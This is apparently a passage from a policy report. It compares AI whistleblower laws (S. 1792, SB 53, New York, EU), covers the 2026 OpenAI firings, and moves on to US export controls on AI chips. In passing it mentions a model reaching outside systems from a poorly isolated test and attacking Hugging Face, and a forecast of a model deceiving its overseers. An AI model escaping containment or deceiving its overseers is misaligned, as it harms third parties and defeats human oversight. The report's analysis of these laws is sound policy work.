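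### The defence-bill amendment and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

The Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft of the same month, would protect much less. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, it would bar AI companies from retaliating against employees and contractors who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law. The remedies, including double back pay, closely match those in S. 1792, but the summary includes no protection for people who warn of a danger that breaks no law.

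The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would narrow the gap somewhat by adding federal requirements that a company could violate. A large developer would have to follow its own published safety framework, and an engineer could report a breach. If the framework doesn't cover how to isolate a test, she has little to report until something goes wrong. The draft counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, so a company that hid an escape would be violating the law, and she would have a stronger case after an attack than before it.

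The draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. If courts applied that suspension to SB 53's employee provisions, staff in California would lose a state protection for warnings of catastrophic danger and gain a federal one that covers only reports of illegal conduct. General state whistleblower laws would remain in force.

### California's employee provisions

SB 53 is the only American law in force written for whistleblowers at AI companies. It forbids frontier developers from punishing covered employees for certain disclosures, or from using contracts or policies to prevent those disclosures. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with power to investigate. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, though developers send their incident reports there.

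The whistleblower must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The statute's usual threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage applies to the second case.

The law also limits protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes contractors and most of a company's engineers, salespeople and managers. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

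SB 53's burden of proof favors employees as much as the airline law's does. Once an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had independent reasons. A court can order temporary relief and award legal fees, but the statute doesn't provide for double back pay. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

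California's general whistleblower law still covers employees outside SB 53's definition. It protects employees in any job who report to any government agency, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law or regulation.

### New York and the European Union

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law is a general whistleblower law that was not written for AI. Since a 2022 amendment, it has protected employees, former employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's activity breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception among the states, most of which protect only reports of illegal activity.

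Under New York's law, a worker can go to almost any public body, but she must first make a good-faith effort to tell her employer. Exceptions apply if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or she reasonably believes her supervisor already knows and won't act. Unlike S. 1792, the law doesn't mention national security. A warning that a model might steal another company's data would therefore be harder to fit under New York's law than a warning that it might shut down a hospital.

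The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive ties protection to breaches of law, but it is broader than American laws with the same test. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, through member states' laws. It protects workers, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. They can report breaches that have happened or are very likely to, and a "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules.

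The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to address a serious danger is often a possible breach of the act. A broad duty of care in American law, which senators have discussed, would have the same effect. Much dangerous conduct by AI developers is legal in the United States, partly because federal law imposes so few duties on them.

Once a worker shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the directive presumes retaliation and the employer must justify its action. No contract or arbitration clause can remove her rights. The directive also protects her if she goes public because authorities failed to act in time, or because she has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public interest is imminent or manifest. None of the American bills or state laws described above protects public disclosures by private-sector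 staff.

### One warning under six laws

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an imagined warning before the attack on Hugging Face. A more detailed version of their example shows how the laws differ. Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer maintains the computers used for cybersecurity tests. A week before a test, she finds a connection that could let the model reach outside systems. Her manager refuses to postpone the test. She reports the problem to a government body recognised by the law in question, and the company dismisses her. She can't name a law that the company has broken.

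| Law or bill | Status on 4 December 2026 | Does it cover her? | Does it cover her warning? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 | Pending | Yes | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Protected |
| Defence-bill amendment | Submitted in June; inclusion in final bill unconfirmed | Yes | Apparently the same as S. 1792 | Protected |
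| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes | Only if she reports a violation of federal AI law | Not protected |
| California SB 53 | In force | Only if managing the risk of critical safety incidents is part of her job | Only if the danger is catastrophic or the company has violated SB 53 | Probably not protected |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | In force | Yes, if she works in New York | Yes, if the danger is to public health or safety | Possibly protected |
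| EU Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | In force | Yes, if she works in the EU | Only if she reasonably suspects an actual or likely breach of the AI Act | Possibly protected |

Her job is the first obstacle to protection under SB 53. She maintains computers, and the company would argue that a separate safety team manages the risk of critical incidents. A colleague on that team who noticed the same fault would be covered, but the people best placed to notice an open connection may not be the ones assigned to manage risk.

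The harm limit would still apply to the safety-team colleague. The actual attack on Hugging Face fell far below it, so SB 53 would not protect him if he warned only of a similar break-in. He would need reasonable cause to believe that the model could do something much worse, such as disable a power grid, and that this risk was foreseeable and material. A week before the test, he might know only that the connection exists.

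Both limits would matter less if the company had promised in its published framework to isolate its tests. The safety-team colleague could then report a violation of SB 53 without showing any risk of mass harm. The engineer could use California's general whistleblower law, because violating the framework violates a state statute. Their protection would depend on how precisely the company had written its promises, and vague ones would leave both unprotected.

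Her decision to speak to her manager first also matters. If she had gone straight to the government, her position under S. 1792 would be weaker for the reason given earlier, and in New York she would have to rely on an exception to the duty to notify her employer.

### Progress in Congress

Grassley introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The companion bill in the U.S. House, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), has the same date. The Senate referred its version to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and Grassley's office announced that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support. By May 2026 the Senate bill had a seventh sponsor, the Democrat Elissa Slotkin, but BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, still listed the referral as the last action.

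The defence bill offered a way around the committee because Congress passes one every year. Grassley and Coons submitted their amendment on 24 June, one of more than 200 that senators filed that day (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which means only that senators could take it up later.

In late September Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. This procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but any senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* explains in covering another bill. The attempt failed, since S. 1792 was still pending on 5 November. Legal 500 doesn't name an objector or give a reason, so it is unclear whether the obstacle was the danger standard, the bill's reach beyond AI companies or something unrelated to its content.

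As of 4 December, it was also unconfirmed whether the final defence bill would include the amendment. The support that congressional leaders had announced that week was for chip restrictions. S. 1792 expires with the present Congress in early January, so if the defence bill passes without the amendment, the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the proposal.

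## Whether whistleblower protection would work

A law against retaliation changes what officials learn only if some employees are keeping quiet now and would trust the law enough to speak. There is little evidence from AI companies on either point, and the better studies are mostly about accounting fraud.

### The supporters' case

Employees are usually the first to see a danger, and with an unreleased model they may be the only people who can. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, argue that insiders matter more as federal oversight shrinks. They cite a Microsoft engineer who told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission in 2024 that the image generator Copilot Designer was producing violent content. Outsiders could have found that fault by using the product, but they can't see whether a test inside a laboratory is properly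 isolated.

Outside inspectors are also scarce. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research only a limited inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for it, says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" but told its own employees not to share its model designs with METR, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

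Supporters add that protection places no burden on companies that don't retaliate. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. If that is true, a ban on such dismissals would not require it to change anything. The supporters' argument is mostly right, though a company that has not retaliated may still have to prove that in court.

### How many staff keep quiet

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing shares.

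Those numbers are weak evidence for a law. The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so someone who let an exaggerated sales demonstration pass was counted with someone who hid a failed safety test. "AI workers" may include many people who have never worked at a frontier laboratory. The percentages also mean little without the number of respondents and Movchan's recruitment method, since people with a grievance are more likely to answer.

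A better-targeted survey is under way. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection, designed it with Coventry University for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI is asking them what concerns they have, what stops them from speaking and which channels they would use. Respondents can skip any question, including the name of their employer, which protects them but makes it hard to know who is answering. AIWI plans to include questions that only insiders could answer and to remove contradictory responses. These checks may catch impostors, but they can't establish whether respondents resemble the thousands of staff who don't answer. AIWI promises to publish a report.

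Many AI staff already dissent publicly. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, and 1,385 others signed a petition in 2026 asking the US government to slow the pace of AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all frontier laboratory employees, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. But signing a petition with more than a thousand others is much safer than reporting one's manager to a regulator.

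### The companies' own policies

AIWI complained in its 2025 appeal, *Call on AI Companies*, that five of the six companies it targeted did not publish their whistleblowing policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI linked to a public policy, xAI described a private one that covered only its employees, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI preferred not to answer. Later that year, four companies said in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that they protected people who reported in good faith, even those who weren't certain of a violation.

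These are the companies' own descriptions of their rules, and the companies can change those rules. Staff may not know the rules, and one insider told the campaigners that it felt "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked its employees whether they would support internal channels. SB 53 now requires large developers to run an anonymous channel, but employees may still not trust it.

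### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT, and Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised.

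Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and Sayidali and colleagues think almost no one could prove retaliation in such a case. The burden of proof in S. 1792 would make it easier for her to do so, provided her warning concerned a danger the bill covers.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company had been looking for the source of a leak about its model designs. Balesni says its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the press, and the three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's secrets with anyone outside the company. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal against designs that hide a model's reasoning.

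Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). Wang says that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, and that she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*).

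ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says that all three people it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that an investigation found a breach of trust beyond what they had described. OpenAI told NPR that they had violated the policies more than once. The company also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason for the firings.

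"Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," Representative Casar said, according to the Common Dreams article of that title. S. 1792 might not treat the fired employees as whistleblowers. The bill does not protect disclosures to METR and Redwood, because they are private nonprofits. Balesni also took his proposal to a senior executive and a board member, and the bill might protect that conversation if the danger was specific enough. A court would then have to decide which conversations led to his firing.

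This gap matters more now that companies have promised, in the White House accord, to rely on outside evaluators. An employee who tells an evaluator something her manager wanted to withhold may have no statutory protection. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) uses the firings as evidence against self-policing. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. Congress could go further by protecting staff who disclose information to licensed auditors.

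### Public resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and published posts accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that staff at several laboratories discussed his posts in group chats and at private dinners. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote. Within days, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development.

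Coxon's resignation drew far more attention than most reports to a regulator would, but it is little evidence of whether S. 1792 would work. He spoke to the public, and the bill doesn't cover public disclosures. He also offered a forecast that many of his colleagues shared. People in his position mostly need freedom from contracts like OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements. S. 1792 is meant for employees who know a particular fact that outsiders don't and want to keep their jobs after reporting it.

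### Whether existing law is enough

When the "Right to Warn" letter appeared, lawyers disagreed about how well existing law would protect AI staff who raised concerns about catastrophe. In TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, Stephen Kohn, who represents whistleblowers, pointed out that about 45 states limit an employer's freedom to fire someone when doing so would go against public policy. He thought this "public policy exception" should cover a valid concern about catastrophe, even if no law had been broken. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor, thought federal law would do little for an employee whose concern didn't fit an existing statute.

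The state public-policy exception that Kohn relies on is less secure than he suggests. California's courts require a worker to tie the public policy to a constitutional provision, statute or regulation, so the exception does not help an engineer who warns of a danger that breaks no law. LawAI notes that the state's general whistleblower law forbids company policies that stop employees from reporting violations. Existing law also covers more dangers in California than in most states, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework violates SB 53.

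### Secrets and foreign rivals

The design of a frontier model would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, so companies have good reason to worry about disclosures. S. 1792 addresses part of this concern by protecting reports to officials but not to journalists. However, those officials include all 535 members of Congress, whose offices vary in how well they can keep secrets.

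Congress handled this problem before in a 1998 law that lets employees of the intelligence agencies take urgent concerns to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. A similar route for AI would send technical secrets to a single secure office. But one office could more easily ignore a warning, so the worker would need a second place to go.

Staff can give many warnings without revealing secrets. An engineer can tell an agency that a test computer has an open internet connection without describing the model on it. Balesni's concern about hidden reasoning was harder to separate from secrets because it was about the model's design.

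### Vague dangers and ordinary disputes

Balesni has written that AI is more than 10% likely to kill everyone, while other researchers think such fears are baseless. If a general belief of this kind were enough for protection, almost any project at a frontier laboratory would count as a danger. The words "substantial and specific" are meant to prevent that, and they mean a court does not have to decide how likely extinction is.

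The boundary would still be uncertain, which is a problem for workers too, because they must decide whether to speak before a judge has ruled. Politicians haven't settled on a standard. Representative Obernolte co-sponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to Legal 500, but the broader draft he released in June 2026 protects only reports of illegal conduct.

Employers have a stronger objection, which is that staff could use the law in ordinary employment disputes. Safety researchers report dangers as part of their job, so nearly all of them will have given a warning that the law might protect. A researcher who expected to be fired for poor work could point to an old memo and force the company to prove its reasons, and double back pay would give them a financial reason to bring the claim.

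Under federal employment law, government employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must prove that the agency acted in reprisal for a disclosure made in the normal course of their work. Congress could write a similar rule for AI safety teams, but it would make claims harder to prove for the people most likely to know about a danger.

### Candour inside the company

OpenAI said of the October firings that its work required "a high degree of trust". Managers who expect a colleague to contact a regulator may write less down or invite fewer people to meetings, which would harm safety work. But dismissals can harm it too. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to raise safety concerns. While at OpenAI, he posted that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what the company did, and very happy to be allowed to say so.

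Some evidence on internal reporting comes from other industries. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million reports that employees made through internal systems at roughly a thousand American companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's use of its system was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less in settlement payments over three years.

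This is a correlation, and a well-managed company might both attract more reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. Stubben and Welch also studied internal reporting systems, not the effect of a legal right to report outside the company. Still, their results suggest that directors shouldn't treat a large number of internal complaints as a bad sign. A company that responds to those complaints gives its staff less reason to call a regulator.

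### Remedies that come too late

Some people who want to help whistleblowers doubt that a right to sue would do much. Much of an AI researcher's wealth may be in her employer's shares, and only a few companies build frontier models. Even if a court awards her lost pay years later, it can't make the other laboratories hire her.

In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of whistleblower claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. US Labor Department investigators found for the worker in 3.6% of cases, and the department's administrative judges in 6.5%. Moberly concluded that officials often rejected claims on narrow legal grounds. S. 1792 sets the same burden of proof, so AI workers may not win many cases under it, even if the rule looks generous on paper.

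The department could uphold few complaints without rejecting good ones, because some complaints are weak and companies often settle strong ones. In its later figures for all the whistleblower laws it enforces, it still upheld only a few percent of complaints outright, while very roughly a fifth ended in settlement. These figures also leave out cases where a manager didn't fire someone because the company's lawyer advised against it under the law. This deterrent effect may be the main benefit of such a law, but it is also the hardest to measure.

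Faster relief would help whistleblowers more than larger awards would. The airline whistleblower law that S. 1792 draws on lets the Labor Department order a worker's reinstatement while her case continues. However, a reinstated researcher whose team no longer trusts her may have a salary but little access to the work she was worried about.

### Who uncovers fraud

The best-known support for the claim that insiders notice what inspectors miss is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. The paper traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17% of detections, compared with 13% for the media, 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

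Employees exposed more frauds than the professionals whose job was to look for them, but still fewer than one in five of those in the sample, which can't include frauds that nobody discovered. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. This supports the argument that whistleblowers need protection, but also the worry that they will suffer even with legal protection.

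AIWI examined six AI and technology cases with publicly named whistleblowers. In each, the person first tried internal channels, and some change at the company followed. One of the six was Timnit Gebru, whom Google pushed out after executives blocked her research on AI ethics. AIWI says her case contributed to the creation of Google's responsible AI unit. These cases are a poor guide to the usual outcome, because warnings that change nothing are less likely to become famous.

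### How far fraud resembles AI risk

Fraud has a legal definition and leaves invoices, accounts and emails that an investigator can check. Some disclosures about AI would be similar. If a company publishes a passing score on a safety test but its own logs record that the model failed, an employee can hand over the logs. The research on fraud is a reasonable guide to such a case.

Reporting a present hazard, such as an open connection on a test computer, is closer to making a workplace safety complaint, because an inspector can go and check. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied such complaints in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), using differences in when states increased unemployment benefits. Employees reported more alleged safety violations when benefits rose, which suggests that fear of losing income keeps some people from reporting physical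 dangers as well as fraud. An AI engineer, however, may mainly fear losing shares worth far more than unemployment benefits.

The comparison with fraud fails when an employee reports a forecast. An employee who predicts that next year's model will deceive its overseers may be right, but neither documents nor inspectors can confirm it. Studies of fraud provide almost no evidence of how often such warnings are correct or what officials would do with them. A statute could stop a company from firing the employee for the prediction, but an agency would still need its own experts to decide whether to act.

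### Paying whistleblowers

S. 1792 would protect whistleblowers without paying them. Coventry University's *AI whistleblowers* argues for financial incentives to offset the career risks of speaking out. The evidence that money encourages reporting is fairly strong. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries.

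Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested the effect more directly in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). Under the False Claims Act, a person can sue a company for defrauding the government and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. The researchers used appeals court decisions that had strengthened these incentives in some parts of the country. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits and longer government investigations. They also increased the share of cases that the government joined and the share that settled. Both shares would be expected to fall if money attracted mainly worthless claims.

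Critics also fear that rewards tempt staff to skip internal channels. The SEC has reported that more than three-quarters of the insiders it rewarded had first raised their concerns within their companies. That figure covers only successful tips, so it leaves out people who went straight to the SEC with weak ones.

Rewards are harder to design for AI because they are a share of a penalty that somebody has to pay first. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share of the maximum would be $300,000, less than a year's pay for an engineer earning $400,000. The FRONTIER Act's penalties of up to $10 million a day could reach $100 million in ten days, and a 10% share of that would be $10 million.

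Neither scheme would pay for a warning about a danger that involved no violation of the law. Paying for forecasts would be unwise because it would reward people for sounding alarmed. Rewards suit proven violations, so they fit tips about smuggled chips more easily than warnings about future models. Congress can therefore pass whistleblower protection now and decide on rewards once AI companies have clearer legal duties.

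### What would settle the question

AIWI's survey would be more useful if AIWI published how many people it invited at each company and what share replied. AIWI could also ask respondents whether they had withheld a specific safety concern from a regulator, and whether a law would have changed their minds.

Large developers in California must already pass internal reports from staff to their directors every quarter. These companies could publish how many reports they received, how many led to a change and how many of the staff who made them left within a year. Comparing those staff with others who made no report would show whether speaking up affects careers, although the numbers at any one company might be too small to publish without identifying someone.

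Since 2022, New York has protected employees who warn of a substantial and specific danger, while California's general whistleblower law protects only those who report violations of law. Several laboratories have staff in both states. If employees in New York report no more dangers than colleagues doing similar work in California, the broader protection may matter less than supporters hope, or staff may not know about it.

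OpenAI could let a neutral arbitrator examine its evidence in the three October dismissals and publish a finding that leaves out trade secrets. The remaining staff would then learn whether their colleagues were dismissed over their handling of confidential information or their statements about safety, though one decision would not show how often AI companies retaliate.

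## How US export controls on AI chips work

Export controls apply to the company that ships a controlled chip, anyone abroad who resells it and, since November 2026, some of the data centres that rent it out. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 left nearly all the details to BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that writes the rules. BIS can change the rules without a vote in Congress or prior public consultation, and has done so often since October 2022, sometimes reversing itself.

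### Lists, licences and customers

An exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Each entry has a code, such as 3A090 for the most advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The code and the destination together determine whether the exporter needs a licence.

BIS reviews applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. For some goods and destinations it applies a presumption of denial, meaning officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale without presuming denial. A "ban" on selling AI chips to China usually means a licence requirement with a presumption of denial. BIS can therefore open the market just by changing the presumption, as it did for some chips in January 2026.

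China belongs to Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a count of 22 members. The chip rules treat Macau the same way as China.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, even if the chips are going to Singapore or Frankfurt. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), BIS repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026 because it had stopped enforcing some other chip rules a year earlier.

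Other controls depend on what the customer will do with the goods. An exporter may need a licence for an ordinary component if it knows the buyer will use the component in a Chinese supercomputer or an advanced chip factory. "Knowledge" includes having good reason to know, so a seller who ignores warning signs can still break the law.

BIS also puts specific foreign organisations on its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send them controlled goods, and often anything else under US jurisdiction. BIS added 140 organisations in December 2024 (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, 2024). On 23 November 2026 it added seven Southeast Asian companies, including the data-centre operator Megaspeed.

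A list of names is easy to evade by setting up a new company. In September 2025 BIS tried to fix this by also applying the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. It then suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless BIS has extended the suspension, the ownership rule is now back in force.

### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia may never enter the United States. BIS regulates such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign-made goods if they are the direct product of specified American software or technology, or if they are made in a factory whose main equipment is itself such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule also covers powerful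 AI chips from designers outside the United States. The government can enforce the rule because BIS could cut factories and designers off from the American suppliers they depend on.

A factory may not know what a chip is for or who really ordered it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a rule for chip factories and the companies that package and test finished chips. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, for example because BIS has approved its designer.

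### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These operations make up most of the computation in training or running an AI model. Manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so their advertised speeds already include the formula's factor of two. Total processing performance is therefore the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number.

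The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, BIS uses the highest value. Manufacturers advertise speeds that assume the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero, but BIS doesn't count that gain.

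The second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the silicon in square millimetres:

$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{applicable die area}}$$

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors count towards the area.

For three Nvidia chips the sums are:

$$\text{A100: } 312 \times 16 = 4{,}992 \qquad 4{,}992 \div 826 \approx 6.0$$

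$$\text{H100: } 989 \times 16 = 15{,}824 \qquad 15{,}824 \div 814 \approx 19.4$$

$$\text{H20: } 148 \times 16 = 2{,}368 \qquad 2{,}368 \div 814 \approx 2.9$$

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. It therefore has the same TPP and performance density, although it runs large models better.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
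|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 | Above | Above |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | about 2,000 | Below | Above |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Above | Above |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Below | Above |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Below | Below |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Above | Above |

### Chips designed to fit the limits

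Under the rule BIS issued in October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if its processing performance, calculated as above, was at least 4,800 and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 only just met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processor but links that ran at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

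Chinese developers could lawfully buy chips that calculated as fast as the ones BIS had restricted but had slower links. Link speed matters in training because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, but engineers can partly make up for slow links by arranging the work differently.

The October 2023 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), removed the link-speed condition, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. The revision also introduced performance density to prevent manufacturers from selling several small chips, each below 4,800, for a customer to combine. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 came under the strictest controls if its density was 5.92 or more.

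A lower tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could ship these to China if they notified BIS 25 days beforehand and it did not object. BIS also extended the licence requirement for the strictest tier to more than 40 countries besides China, to make resale harder.

Nvidia's H20 avoided both tiers. Its TPP of 2,368 is below the 2,400 limit, and its density of 2.9 is too low for the other test. Nvidia used a die the size of the H100's and disabled much of the processor. The disabled part still counts toward the die's area, so it lowers the density.

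The H20 has faster memory than the H100, but TPP does not measure memory speed. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. For a model with 50 billion active parameters stored at one byte each, that is 50 gigabytes per token. An H20 could read all 50 gigabytes at most 80 times a second and an H100 at most 67 times, so the H20 could be faster in a single conversation even though its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's. The H100 is far better for training or for serving many users at once.

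### Chipmaking machines and memory

Since October 2022 BIS has also controlled the machines for making advanced chips, to keep China from replacing the restricted chips with its own. Exporters need a licence for listed machines, and for many other items they know are going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. Logic chips, which do calculations, count as advanced from roughly the 14- to 16-nanometre generation onward. American citizens and companies also need a licence to help such a factory, even if no American product is involved.

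Companies outside the United States make the most important chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography scanners, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and Tokyo Electron in Japan makes other essential tools. The United States persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own controls, which don't exactly match the American ones.

In December 2024 BIS issued a rule covering high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. A Chinese company that can produce a good processor still needs this memory, and most of it comes from South Korea. The rule created or revised 16 entries on the control list for memory, machines and related software, and it extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*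 (2024) explains. BIS exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that it judged to have adequate controls, and Congress now wants to close that gap.

### Three reversals in a year

The Biden administration's last major chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared on 15 January 2025. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and limits on the total computing power that most other countries could import. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later adopted. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). Days before that deadline, BIS announced it would not enforce the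 rule.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20. BIS did this by letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company without publishing a rule. The letter applied to chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, which the TPP limits did not cover. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales in China.

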